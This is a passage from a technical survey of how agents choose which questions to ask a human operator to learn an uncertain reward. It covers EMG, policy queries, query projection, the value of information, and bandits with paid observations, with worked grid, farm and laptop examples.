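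Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) compared this policy-entropy rule with EMG in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*. They objected that the rule ignores how likely the agent is to reach the state and how much a wrong action there would matter. They used Ramachandran and Amir's model of how people choose actions to work out what an answer reveals about the reward.

Their first test used a grid of 441 squares with two hidden regions, each of which could be a goal or a puddle. The agent chose among 2,500 possible reward functions and could ask five questions. They repeated the test with four values of the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

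| γ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | EMG is well ahead throughout; policy entropy does about as well as random questions |
| 0.9 | EMG is ahead on questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | The gap narrows, and policy entropy is ahead on questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | EMG is ahead again |

EMG always chose the best first question, as expected. With γ = 0.2, only the next few steps count, so EMG asks about squares near the start. With γ = 0.999, the agent will spend almost all its time wherever it settles, so EMG asks about squares around the goal and ignores the puddle. The policy-entropy rule, which doesn't favor either area in this way, does best at intermediate values of γ. There is little structure to exploit there, and because EMG chooses each question as if it were the last, it can produce a worse set of five.

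The second test was a driving game with infinitely many states, so neither rule could consider every question. The policy-entropy rule assessed each question about 200 times faster than EMG and did better when the agent had less than about three seconds to choose. With more time, EMG did better. The best method used policy entropy to rank 16 random questions, then used EMG to assess them in that order until time ran out. It matched or beat each rule alone at every time limit. This is probably the most useful result in the paper for an agent with a large map, because the agent doesn't have to choose between a fast rule and an accurate one.

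### Learning the reward and learning the policy from demonstrations

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that choose a starting state and watch an expert act from there. It proposes two rules for choosing that state. *Reward-EIG* (expected information gain) picks the state whose demonstration should reveal most about the reward. *PAC-EIG* picks the one whose demonstration should reveal most about the agent's mistakes, that is, about whether its current choice in each state is right, nearly right or clearly wrong compared with each alternative action. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the agent's regret is below a small number ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

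Once the agent knows that one action is better than another, Reward-EIG may still choose queries about how much better it is, while PAC-EIG chooses other queries.

They also give small examples where older rules fail. In one of two states, the first action is worth 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1, so the first is clearly right. In the other state, each action is worth 2 or 3, so the agent can't be sure which is better. The policy-entropy rule scores the first state at 1.0 and the second at 0.86, and asks about the state where the agent already knows what to do. It does so because an imperfect expert would choose the first action 99.97% of the time if it were worth 5 and 99.9994% of the time if it were worth 7, and the rule treats these as two different policies. (The example depends on the exact form of the rule. The version that Cohn, Durfee and Singh describe looks only at which action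 is optimal, so it would score the first state at zero.)

In 2018, Brown, Cui and Niekum proposed another rule, under which the agent asks for a demonstration from the state where it could plausibly lose the most. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row. One action earns 2 and the other −2 at the first choice, the rewards are 10 and −10 at the second, and the agent doesn't know which action is better at either. The possible loss is greatest at the first choice, where the agent could still make both mistakes, so the agent asks about that one. With γ = 0.9, and an agent equally likely to start at either choice, the expected regret is 10.5. Learning the right action for the first choice reduces it to 9.5, and learning it for the second reduces it to 1. Although the rule can lead the agent to ask the less useful question, it was one of the stronger ones in their experiments.

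A rule that picks the state where the expert's next action is hardest to predict failed on a map with a "jail", which the agent can't leave and where all actions are equivalent. An expert in jail acts at random, so the rule picked the jail for every demonstration and the agent learned nothing. Both EIG rules led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches its target after a finite expected number of demonstrations, the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes. But the bound is very loose. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ε = δ = 0.1 and a fairly reliable expert, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations, while the agent in their experiment on a map of that size needed about 50.

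That experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with random rewards and only two possible starting squares, and asked the expert for one action at a time. The rule that reached that result in 50 questions was a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies each possible mistake by the expected number of visits to the state. It had much lower regret than Reward-EIG. Plain PAC-EIG, which doesn't account for visits, did about as well as Reward-EIG. So looking for mistakes instead of rewards didn't help much by itself, and the advantage came from looking for mistakes in states the agent was likely to visit.

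On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, Reward-EIG and the regret-based rules did about equally well at learning the reward and at learning a policy. This makes sense, because knowing almost any of the rewards is of some use to an agent that might start on any square.

These methods relied on sampling that works only for small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling with a neural network that estimates the long-term value of each action and how uncertain that value is. On small grids, Reward-EIG chose its demonstrations nearly as well with the network as with full sampling. The paper also tests the network on Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a spacecraft has to land safely. Starting from one demonstration, the agent picked from 100 starting states and saw ten steps of expert flying each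 time. Both Reward-EIG and the plausible-loss rule did substantially better than random choices. The paper doesn't test PAC-EIG, so it isn't known whether weighting by visits helps as much on large problems as it did on the grid.

### When the reward must carry over

The strongest reason to reduce uncertainty about the reward itself is that the agent may need the reward in another environment. Lindner and colleagues concede that IDRL, which they designed for a single environment, might not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises. Its estimates are less accurate away from the chosen routes, which is harmless until the environment changes.

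Under some conditions, it is best to ask about the most uncertain reward. Suppose a robot will later work on many maps, and each offers a free choice between two of n places picked at random. Its beliefs about the places' rewards are independent and normal, with equal means. An answer about one place is useful only on the fraction 2/n of maps that include it. On those maps, the answer adds about 0.4 times the standard deviation of that place's reward for each visit, because the robot will go there after good news and to the other place after bad news. The average value over all maps is therefore about 0.8/n times the standard deviation, so the robot should ask about the place with the largest standard deviation.

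Equal means are important here because if the quarry were almost certainly terrible, its exact reward would matter only on maps where the alternative is about as bad. An agent with some idea of which maps it will face can therefore choose better questions by averaging each question's value over those maps than by considering uncertainty alone. Lindner and colleagues suggest extending IDRL in this way, to look for a reward model that gives good policies over a distribution of environments.

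*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) takes a similar approach for robots that learn from comparisons. Different reward functions often lead to the same behaviour, and a robot wastes questions if it tries to tell those functions apart. The method asks questions that distinguish between rewards only as far as they lead to different behaviour, and the designer can include information about where the robot will work. The method was up to 85% better than the previous best method at learning rewards that transferred to new settings.

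*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives this idea a worst-case definition. The information gain of a piece of feedback is how much it reduces the harmful ambiguity remaining for a given use of the reward. Because the agent has to choose before it sees the answer, it picks the feedback with the largest worst-case gain. A question that is very informative for one use of the reward can therefore have no gain for another.

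An agent may also be able to choose the environment in which the expert gives a demonstration. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environments that are hardest to transfer to are those where a demonstration would give the most new information. Existing demonstrations give little information about some combinations of rewards, so the agent's estimates of those combinations still have large errors. These errors lead to worse policies in environments where the best policy depends on those combinations. The method first collects a few demonstrations without choosing the environments and uses them to make a rough estimate of the reward. It then uses that estimate to find the environment with the most left to learn and asks for a demonstration there. That demonstration also makes it less useful to ask for one in any other environment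 that depends on the same combinations.

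## The best question when any question may be asked

An agent that asks only about single states might be overlooking a better question. If it could ask anything, it would do best to ask which policy to follow, since a truthful answer would tell it what to do in every state. But the nine-square grid alone has 65,536 policies, because the agent can take any of four actions in each of the eight squares before the goal. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) therefore considers *k-response queries*, which can be about anything but have only k possible answers. A yes-or-no question, for example, has k = 2.

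For any k, the best question can provably take the form of a choice between k things the agent could do. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) applies this result to MDPs, where the things the agent could do are policies. A *policy query* lists k policies and asks the operator which is best.

The idea of the proof is to replace each answer with the policy it would lead to. On the farm, the robot could ask whether the pump matters. It would take the pond track after "yes" and the orchard track after "no", so it could just as well ask which of the two tracks the farmer prefers. The same replacement works for any question:

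1. Work out which policy the agent would follow after each of the k answers.
2. Ask the operator to choose between those policies instead.
3. Whatever the true rewards are, the operator picks the best policy on the list. This is at least as good as the one the original answer would have led to, because that policy is on the list too.

Since the new question does at least as well for every possible reward function, it also does at least as well on average.

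The agent can merge all the answers that lead to the same policy without losing anything, so k can be small even when a state's exact reward might be any of hundreds of numbers. If the robot would take one track whenever the pond is worth more than 1 and the other track otherwise, asking for the pond's exact reward is no better than asking whether it is more than 1.

### Two ways to score a list of policies

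The *expected posterior utility* (EPU) of a question is the average return if the agent hears the answer and then follows the best policy it can find:

EPU(q) = Σ P(o) · (best expected return after answer o), summed over the answers o.

Subtracting the best return the agent expects without asking gives the expected myopic gain, so the same question maximises both.

The *expected utility of selection* (EUS) applies only to lists of options. It is the average return if the agent simply follows whichever policy the operator picks:

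EUS(q) = Σ P(r) · (return under r of the best policy on the list), summed over the reward functions r.

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate the difference in *Optimal Recommendation Sets* with an example about laptops. One laptop is fast but has almost no battery life, another is slow with long battery life, and two are moderate. Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travelling executives who care only about battery life. A shop that can recommend only one laptop should choose a moderate one, which has an expected utility of 0.55.

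| Pair offered to the customer | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|
| The two moderate laptops | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| The two extreme laptops | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Either pair reveals what kind of customer it is, so the shop can recommend the ideal laptop, which has a utility of 1. But a customer who has to buy one of the two laptops on offer is much better off choosing between the extremes.

The pair with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU, and this is true in general when people choose correctly. For any list, EPU is at least as high as EUS, because the agent can always follow the chosen policy and may find a better one. If we replace each policy in a list with the one the agent would follow if the operator picked it, the new list's EUS is at least the old list's EPU, by the argument in the proof above. No list can therefore have an EPU above the highest possible EUS, and the list with the highest EUS reaches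 that limit. The converse is false, since the two moderate laptops have the highest EPU but not the highest EUS.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved this result in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*. The result saves a great deal of planning, because the agent has to plan again for each answer to find a list's EPU, but to find its EUS the agent only needs to know how well the listed policies do under each reward function. The result also means that an agent gains nothing by asking the operator to compare imaginary options that the agent couldn't carry out.

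### Can a question about one state be the best?

A state query with two possible answers can't beat the best query that asks the operator to choose between two policies. In the even tree, where each leaf is worth 0 or 2, asking about one leaf is worth 0.40. The agent chooses left or right at each of three forks, so it has eight policies, which make 28 pairs to check. Every policy returns 1 on average before the agent asks, and the table shows how much a choice between two policies adds to this if the agent follows the operator's pick.

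| How the two policies differ | Pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the fork the agent is trying to avoid | 4 | 0.04 |
| Only at the fork the agent is heading for | 4 | 0.36 |
| At both lower forks, with the same first move | 4 | 0.38 |
| Only in the first move | 4 | 0.38 |
| In the first move and at one or both lower forks | 12 | 0.40 |

Policies that choose at random can't do better, because their returns are averages of these eight. The limit is therefore 0.40, and asking about a single leaf reaches it. No yes-or-no question of any kind would help this agent more. (Asking which of all eight policies is best would be worth 0.70, but the operator would have to consider eight policies.)

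State queries don't always do this well. Suppose the robot can stay at home for a return of 0 or walk down a lane past nine fields, each independently worth 1 or −1 with equal probability, and there is no discounting. If it asks about one field, it will walk down the lane when that field is worth 1, for an expected return of 1, and otherwise stay at home, so the question is worth 0.5. If it asks "Should I walk down the lane?", the operator can add up all nine rewards before answering, and the question is worth about 1.23. With only one field in the lane, both questions would be worth 0.5.

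In the tree, each run ends at a single leaf, so one leaf's reward can be enough to decide where to go. In the lane, each field contributes only a small part of the return. A state query can fall well short of the limit when the important rewards are spread over many states, although the operator doesn't have to add them up to answer it.

### Building a good list

The nine-square grid has about 2.1 billion pairs of policies, so the agent can't check them all. Viappiani and Boutilier build the list greedily. They start with the option that looks best before the agent asks anything, then repeatedly add the one that raises EUS the most. This still requires considering every option at each step, which is impractical when the options are policies.

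Zhang and colleagues instead find each new policy with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. They assume a finite list of candidate reward functions, each with a known probability. A new policy is useful only for the candidates under which it beats everything already on the list, so the program maximises

Σ P(r) · max(return of the new policy under r − best return on the list under r, 0), summed over the candidates r.

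The program describes the new policy by its expected visits to each state-action pair, and constraints keep these visits consistent with the transition probabilities. Each candidate has a yes-or-no variable that determines whether the policy is credited with its margin over the current list for that candidate, which may be negative. The solver chooses the policy and these variables together, so it never has to list all the policies. The computation grows moderately with the number of states and actions, but in the worst case exponentially with the number of candidates.

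#### Policies for groups of candidates

The yes-or-no variables select a group of candidates, and the new policy is the optimal one for that group's mean reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that every policy in a list with the highest EUS is optimal for the mean reward of some subset of the candidates. If a policy weren't optimal for the mean reward of the candidates under which the operator picks it, the agent could raise EUS by replacing it with one that was.

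For example, suppose the farmer is worried about birds in the orchard, the pump at the pond, or sheep in the meadow, and each worry is equally likely. The robot can also stand on a hill and watch both the pond and the meadow. The table shows the return from going to each place.

| Destination | Birds | Pump | Sheep | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Pond | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
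| Meadow | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Hill | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4.67 |

The best pair to offer is the orchard and the hill, which has an EUS of (10 + 7 + 7)/3 = 8. If the worry is the pump or the sheep, the hill returns 7, while the pond and the meadow each return 5 on average. But the hill isn't the best place for any single worry, so a robot that considered only the best policy for each candidate would leave it out and get an EUS of at most 6.67.

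To find the best pair, the robot can try every way of splitting the candidates into two groups and plan for the mean of each group. Three candidates can be split in only three ways and ten in 511, regardless of the number of policies. Thirty candidates can be split in over 500 million ways, so the robot still needs the greedy method for larger problems.

#### How good the greedy list is

If returns can't be negative, a greedy list of k policies has an EUS of at least

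1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

times the highest possible. This is 75% for two policies and about 70% for three, and it falls towards 63% as k grows. The guarantee holds because EUS is *submodular*, meaning that an extra policy adds less to a longer list than to a shorter one that it contains. With the laptops, the greedy method starts with a moderate model and adds an extreme one, for an EUS of 0.8 out of a possible 1.0.

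This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it covers the total return, including what the agent would have earned without asking. Suppose staying in the shed is certain to return 10. Trip A returns 11.1 or 8.8, depending on one of the farmer's unknown preferences. A second unknown preference determines which of trips B and C returns 11 and which returns 8.9. All possibilities are equally likely. The greedy method starts with the shed and adds trip A, which gives an EUS of 10.55. Offering B and C instead would always return 11. The greedy list therefore achieves 96% of the best total, but only 55% of the best gain over staying in the shed (0.55 instead of 1). The guaranteed 75% of 11 is 8.25, which is less than the robot would get by staying in the shed without asking.

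Cohn and colleagues state the same percentages for the gain itself, but this example contradicts that claim. For two policies, however, the greedy method always achieves at least half of the best gain. Adding the best pair to the current plan can't gain more than the sum of what each policy would gain alone, so one of the two must gain at least half as much as the pair. The greedy method adds the single policy that gains the most, so it gains at least that much.

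An alternative is *query iteration*, which starts with any list, replaces each policy with the best policy given that the operator picked the original, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round requires solving only k ordinary planning problems and, if the answers are error-free, can't make the list worse. It can get stuck on a poor list, so it has no guarantee like the greedy method's. In an example with five products, Viappiani and Boutilier found that it reached the best pair from every starting pair in at most two rounds.

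Zhang and colleagues tested the greedy method on a robot that collects rocks on a 5-by-30 grid. The robot starts in the middle of one long side and makes four moves, each straight ahead or diagonally forward. Under each of ten equally likely reward functions, a different group of rocks is valuable and all the others are worth −1. In one version, every valuable rock is worth 1. In another, valuable rocks are worth 2 under half of the reward functions, and in a third they are worth 5 under just one.

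The greedy pair was nearly as valuable as the optimal pair and took much less time to find. It always beat the best of 10 randomly generated pairs, each made of policies optimal for the mean of some subset. In the version with rocks worth 5, it also beat the best of 50 random pairs and matched the optimal pair. Few policies collect those rocks, so random sampling is likely to miss those policies.

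### When the operator makes mistakes

The claim that a policy query is always best assumes that the operator compares policies without error. Suppose the farmer always knows what the pond is worth but picks the better of two tracks only 80% of the time. On the original farm, asking about the pond is still worth 8.64, while asking the farmer to choose a track is worth 4.97. People may well find it easier to judge a fact about one place than a complete plan, so a state query could be better even when the theory ranks it lower.

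The two scores can also differ when the person makes mistakes. Viappiani and Boutilier show that if the person picks each inferior option with the same small probability, the set with the highest EUS among sets of up to k options still has the highest EPU. This isn't always true if the person is more likely to confuse options of similar value. In the exponential model described earlier, where the chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(λ × utility), the highest EUS for a choice between two options can be up to 0.279/λ below the highest EPU.

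That limit is tight when answers are reliable but not when they are noisy. In the example with five products, whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, setting λ = 1 makes the answers very noisy. Asking about the pair with the highest EUS is then worth 0.005, while the best question is worth 0.020. Both values are far smaller than the limit of 0.279, so the limit gives no useful assurance here.

The claim also depends on the agent asking only one question. Cohn and colleagues prove that it fails for a series of questions, where the agent may do better by asking which of several groups of policies contains the best one.

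### Turning a policy query into one that people can answer

Even a farmer who never makes mistakes may struggle to compare two complete policies. The difficulty is smaller when another program answers. In *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021), one agent offers another a short list of promises, each with a deadline and a probability of success, and states how much it would value each one. The other agent adds its own value for each promise and picks the promise with the highest total.

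People need simpler questions. In product recommendation, Vendrov and colleagues let the system ask users to compare *partial items*, described by only a few attributes. For the general problem, Cohn proposes *query projection*. The agent first finds the best policy query, then chooses the permitted question whose answer best predicts the operator's answer to that query. It measures the remaining uncertainty by *conditional entropy*, which is zero if the permitted question would reveal the preferred policy with certainty.

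In the farm example with the quarry, the robot was least sure about the quarry, but only the pond question was useful. The best policy query there is "orchard or pond?" Projection picks the pond question because the pond's reward determines the answer to that query, while the quarry's reward doesn't affect it. Projection also needs much less planning than calculating the full value of every question, because the agent plans only when it builds the policy query and then compares probabilities.

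Cohn proves that the gain lost by asking the substitute question is at most (1 − e^(−H)) times the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, where H is the remaining entropy in natural units. The loss is zero when H is zero, but otherwise the bound can be very loose, because entropy doesn't measure how much the uncertainty affects returns.

An example in the thesis, intended to show the advantage of projection, actually shows this weakness. There are three equally likely reward functions. Options 1, 2 and 3 are each worth their own number under the matching function and −300 under the other two, while option 4 is always worth 0. The ideal question is "3 or 4?", which is worth 1, but the agent may ask only one of these:

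| Permitted question | Value | Uncertainty left about "3 or 4?" | Uncertainty left about the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 4?" | 0.33 | 0.67 bits | 0.67 bits |
| "2 or 3?" | 0 | 0.46 bits | 0.92 bits |

Cohn concludes that projection picks "1 or 4?" and that a rule for reducing uncertainty about the best option picks "2 or 3?", but the figures in the table give the opposite result. If the answer to "2 or 3?" is 3, the probability that option 3 is right rises from one third to two thirds (the operator picks at random if both are worth −300). The answer is informative but doesn't justify risking a return of −300, so the agent still chooses option 4. The limit on the loss is about 83, although the agent can't lose more than 1. An agent could guard against such cases by using projection to make a shortlist and then calculating the full value of each question on it.

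#### Experiments with short trajectories

Zhang and colleagues use projection to choose *trajectory queries*, in which the robot shows the operator k short runs from the same state and asks which is closest to what the operator would do. For each policy in the greedy list, the robot picks one of the reward functions under which that policy is the best on the list, and simulates the optimal behaviour for that reward function. It uses these runs rather than runs of the listed policies because a compromise such as standing on the hill may not look like anything the operator would choose. The robot repeats the simulation from different starting states and picks the state from which the answer should reveal most about the ideal policy query.

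One experiment compared projection with two earlier rules on the rock-collecting task, using 40 random layouts for each setting. *Belief change* picks the starting state where the answer should shift the robot's probabilities the most. *Disagreement* picks the starting state where the optimal runs for different reward functions are farthest apart.

| Reward functions | Runs shown | Result |
|---|---|---|
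| 5 or 10 | 2 | Projection beats both rules, by more when some rocks are worth 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 4 | Projection's advantage is smaller |
| 10 | 8 | Projection's advantage is smaller, and all trajectory queries fall further behind the greedy policy query |

When the robot can show only two runs, it has to decide which distinction matters most, and the policy query identifies that distinction. With eight runs and ten reward functions, almost any varied selection reveals a lot, so choosing carefully matters less. It is also hard to find eight short runs from one state that are as informative as eight full policies. Projection took a few seconds longer than the other two rules, which only have to score each state.

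A driving task shows how the rules differ. The robot considers five kinds of driver: one who avoids other cars, one who tries to hit them, one who changes lanes just before a collision, and two who avoid cars but prefer the leftmost or rightmost lane. When the robot could show two runs, projection did as well as the greedy policy query, and belief change did worse. The most useful comparison is between a run that hits the car ahead and one that avoids it. Under the disagreement rule, the robot instead compares the leftmost run with the rightmost, since these are farthest apart, so it asks which lane the driver prefers before finding out whether the driver wants to crash.

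## Several questions, and when to ask them

Expected myopic gain (EMG) scores each question as if no others would follow, so an agent using it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a path crosses two states, A and B, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −3, and the agent can refuse the path and get a safe return of 0. Each state has a mean of −1, so the path's expected return is −2 and the agent refuses it.

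If the agent learns that A is worth +1, the path's expected return rises to 1 − 1 = 0, which only ties with the safe option. If A is worth −3, the path looks even worse. So asking only about A gains the agent nothing, and the same is true of B. But if the agent asks about both, there is a one-in-four chance that both are worth +1. In that case it takes the path and collects 2, so the two answers together are worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

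If there is any penalty for asking, an agent that uses EMG asks neither question. An agent that looked one question further ahead would ask about A, then about B only if A turned out to be worth +1. It would ask 1.5 questions on average, so this plan is worthwhile whenever the penalty per question is less than 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3.

### Complements and substitutes

Chen and Waggoner (*Informational Substitutes*, 2017) call pieces of information *complements* if each is worth more once you have the others, and *substitutes* if each is worth less. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and you can't tell that from either one alone.

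Questions about rewards can be substitutes or complements. In the even tree, asking about leaf 3 is worth 0.40. Asking about leaf 5 next is worth 0.04 or 0.36, depending on the first answer, for an average of 0.20, so these two questions are substitutes. Questions tend to be complements when a rival policy is so far behind the leading one that it would take several favorable answers to close the gap.

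This matters for greedy selection, where the agent picks the best question, then the best one to add to it, and so on. If the questions are substitutes, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size. This guarantee applies to the gain from asking, unlike the similar one for lists of policies, because asking no questions gains nothing. For complements, Chen and Waggoner show that no algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best value unless it evaluates exponentially many sets, even when the unknown facts are independent coin flips. For example, if ten particular questions out of twenty are useful only as a complete set, evaluating nine of them together gives no sign that they belong to it, and there are 184,756 sets of ten to try. An agent with a map can usually do better, since it can tell that A and B lie on the same path.

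Finding the best sequence is still intractable in general. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) give efficient methods for planning observations optimally when the unknown quantities form a chain. But they prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard even for networks where at most one route connects any two quantities, which probably makes it much harder than NP-complete problems. Independent rewards don't make the planning easy either. On a map of 1,000 states, each worth 0, 1 or 2, three exact answers can leave the agent with any of about 4.5 billion beliefs, and it would have to find the best policy for each.

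### Two questions in a row

Cohn and colleagues tested whether EMG still does well when an agent can ask two questions. The agent asks the question with the highest EMG, updates its beliefs, and uses EMG again to choose the second. They compared the resulting improvement in return with the improvement from every fixed pair of questions.

| Reward queries | Two random questions | EMG used twice | Best fixed pair | All-knowing choice |
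|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.0907 | 0.0960 | 0.0968 | 0.134 |
| Grid | 1.60 | 2.31 | 2.13 | 4.42 |

In the grid, EMG beat the best fixed pair, even though that pair was chosen with hindsight. This was possible because EMG's second question can depend on the first answer. The path example shows how this helps if the agent can also choose to visit a state C, worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, instead of taking the path. Every fixed pair of questions is then worth 0.5. But an agent can ask about A first, then ask about B if A is worth +1 and about C if A is worth −3. The second question is worth 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so this plan is worth 0.75.

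EMG wouldn't find this plan. Only C is worth asking about by itself, so an agent using EMG starts there. No single question about A or B can help it afterwards, so it ends up with 0.5. EMG's advantage over a fixed pair is that it adapts to the first answer, but it doesn't account for how that answer could make the next question useful. In the even tree, adapting doesn't help, because leaves 5 and 6 are the best ones to ask about second whatever the agent learns about leaf 3. Something similar probably explains why EMG only matched the best fixed pair in the tree experiment.

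For questions about transitions, EMG did slightly better in the tree (0.0386 against 0.0379) but worse in the grid (1.17 against 1.25). These results are encouraging, but they don't show that EMG is close to the best adaptive plan, which Cohn and colleagues couldn't compute because the answers can take a continuous range of values.

The agent could also keep asking about transitions in the grid. Each further question generally added less than the one before, so for any given penalty per question, asking more eventually lowered the net return.

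### Information the agent did not expect

In another test, the agent asks one question and then unexpectedly receives the answers to one or two more, chosen at random. The table shows how much more the agent gains if it chooses its own question by EMG instead of at random.

| Extra answers | EMG's lead in the tree | EMG's lead in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0046 (9%) | 0.38 (45%) |
| One | 0.0023 (3%) | 0.36 (25%) |
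| Two | 0.001 (1%) | 0.30 (15%) |

The lead almost disappears in the tree but shrinks by only about a fifth in the grid, where choosing the question carefully is still useful. The percentage falls in the grid mostly because the extra answers raise both scores.

The extra information also makes EMG overestimate the value of its question. For the question about transitions in the tree, EMG predicts a gain of 0.0212, but Cohn and colleagues found that the question added only 0.0164 when one extra answer arrived and 0.0121 when two did. If asking carried a penalty of 0.018, the agent would have asked and ended up worse off. An agent that knows in advance that it will learn something without asking should take this into account, but EMG has no way to do so.

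### Waiting until an answer would change the next action

An agent that can reach its operator later may do better to act before asking. Cohn and colleagues propose that the agent find the question with the highest EMG and work out its best policy for each possible answer. If all these policies begin with the same action, the agent takes that action without asking and repeats the process in the next state. Otherwise, it asks the question.

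In the tree, the best question about transitions concerns an action at the right-hand fork. The answer can't affect the first move, and it is useless if the agent ends up at the left-hand fork, which happens about half the time. An agent that waits until after its first move to ask can choose a question about the fork it has reached.

In the grid, the rule raised the average improvement for transition queries from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent waited until it knew which of the penalised squares it had come near. Even waiting for a random time raised the average to 0.750.

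For reward queries, the improvement stayed at 1.23. The best squares to ask about are 1 and 3, which are both next to the start, so the answer can affect the agent's first step. Under the rule, the agent therefore asks immediately, as it would have done anyway. Waiting a random amount of time before asking lowered the score to 1.18, because the agent sometimes took that first step without the information.

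Waiting to ask can help if the answer matters only after an unlikely event. Once the agent in the even tree knows that leaf 3 is worth 2, a question about leaf 5 is worth 0.04 at the start but 0.40 after a slip to the right-hand fork. If a question costs 0.10, the agent should set off without asking and query the operator only if it slips, for an average net gain of 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.03. An agent that compares EMG with the cost at every step will do this without a special rule.

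### Noisy answers and the greedy trap

Repeated noisy answers to the same question can also be complements. On the original farm, if the farmer gives the right answer 52% of the time, hearing "pump" once isn't enough to send the robot to the pond, but hearing it twice is, if the errors are independent. Two answers are therefore worth about 0.10, although one is worth nothing. A hundred answers are worth about 2.3, and the total approaches 8.64, the value of perfect information, as the number grows. With a penalty of 0.01 per answer, asking for a hundred would be well worthwhile, but a robot that used EMG would never ask for the first.

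Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described this effect in 1984. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that each action is best for a whole region of beliefs, so information is worthless if it leaves the agent's belief in the same region. The robot prefers the orchard whenever the probability that the pump matters is below 3/7, and a single weak answer can't raise that probability from 0.4 to 3/7.

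Whitmeyer also proves that the effect disappears if the agent always gets information in the form most useful for its decision. For example, a 1% chance of an exact answer from the farmer is worth 1% of 8.64. So a robot might do better to wait for a rare moment of the farmer's full attention than to collect many distracted replies.

If an agent divides a limited number of noisy measurements evenly among several options, it may measure each one too few times to learn anything useful. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, find that an agent choosing among many identical options often does better by measuring only some of them, but more thoroughly.

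### Bandits with paid observations

The simplest setting for studying this trade-off is a *bandit*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In the version that Krueger and colleagues study, the agent always receives the reward of the arm it chooses, but sees that reward only if it pays a cost c. Regret here means the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, plus the total cost of the agent's observations.

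A greedy agent stops asking too early because one more observation rarely changes which arm looks best. Suppose one arm is known to succeed half the time, and another has succeeded in two of eight trials. Starting from a uniform prior, the agent estimates the second arm's success rate at 3/10. Another success would raise this estimate only to 4/11, and the estimate would pass one half only after five successes in a row.

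Paying for observations also makes the problem harder in the long run. In the worst case, regret over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reason is as follows:

- To tell apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ, an agent needs about 1/Δ² observations. If it doesn't bother and picks the wrong arm, it loses nΔ.
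- In an ordinary bandit, an observation of the worse arm costs Δ, so telling the arms apart costs about 1/Δ. The hardest case is where this equals nΔ, which gives Δ = n^(−1/2) and a regret of n^(1/2).
- With paid observations, each one costs c however close the arms are, so the total is c/Δ². This equals nΔ when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), which gives a regret of c^(1/3) · n^(2/3).

With c = 1 and a million rounds, these rates give a regret of 1,000 for the ordinary bandit and 10,000 for the paid one. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* that no algorithm can improve on the c^(1/3) · n^(2/3) rate. At this rate, making each observation eight times as expensive only doubles the worst-case regret, because the agent buys fewer observations.

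In the worst case, the gap shrinks as n grows. If the gap is fixed, the regret need only grow with the logarithm of n. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, show that a single algorithm can achieve this and also stay close to the n^(2/3) rate when an adversary sets the rewards. Their agent can pay to observe any arm, including ones it didn't choose.

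In a bandit with fixed average rewards, the agent should ask all its questions at the beginning. Krueger and colleagues point out that if it doesn't ask in one round, it enters the next with the same information and less time to use an answer. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that any strategy can be replaced, without increasing expected regret, by one that makes all its observations first and then sticks to a single arm, even if some arms cost more to observe than others. This result doesn't carry over to agents that move around a map, because they can learn something just by moving. For example, the agent in the even tree can't tell whether its question is worth the cost until it finds out whether it has slipped.

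### The mind-changing cost heuristic

To avoid stopping too early, Krueger and colleagues estimate the cost of changing the agent's mind instead of the value of one more observation. Their *mind-changing cost heuristic* pays for another observation if and only if

c · m < α · R,

where R is the expected regret of committing to the current best arm for all remaining rounds, and α is a setting that controls how readily the agent pays. The number m estimates how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up:

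m = 2 · min [(T + 1) · Δ]², rounded up and at least 1.

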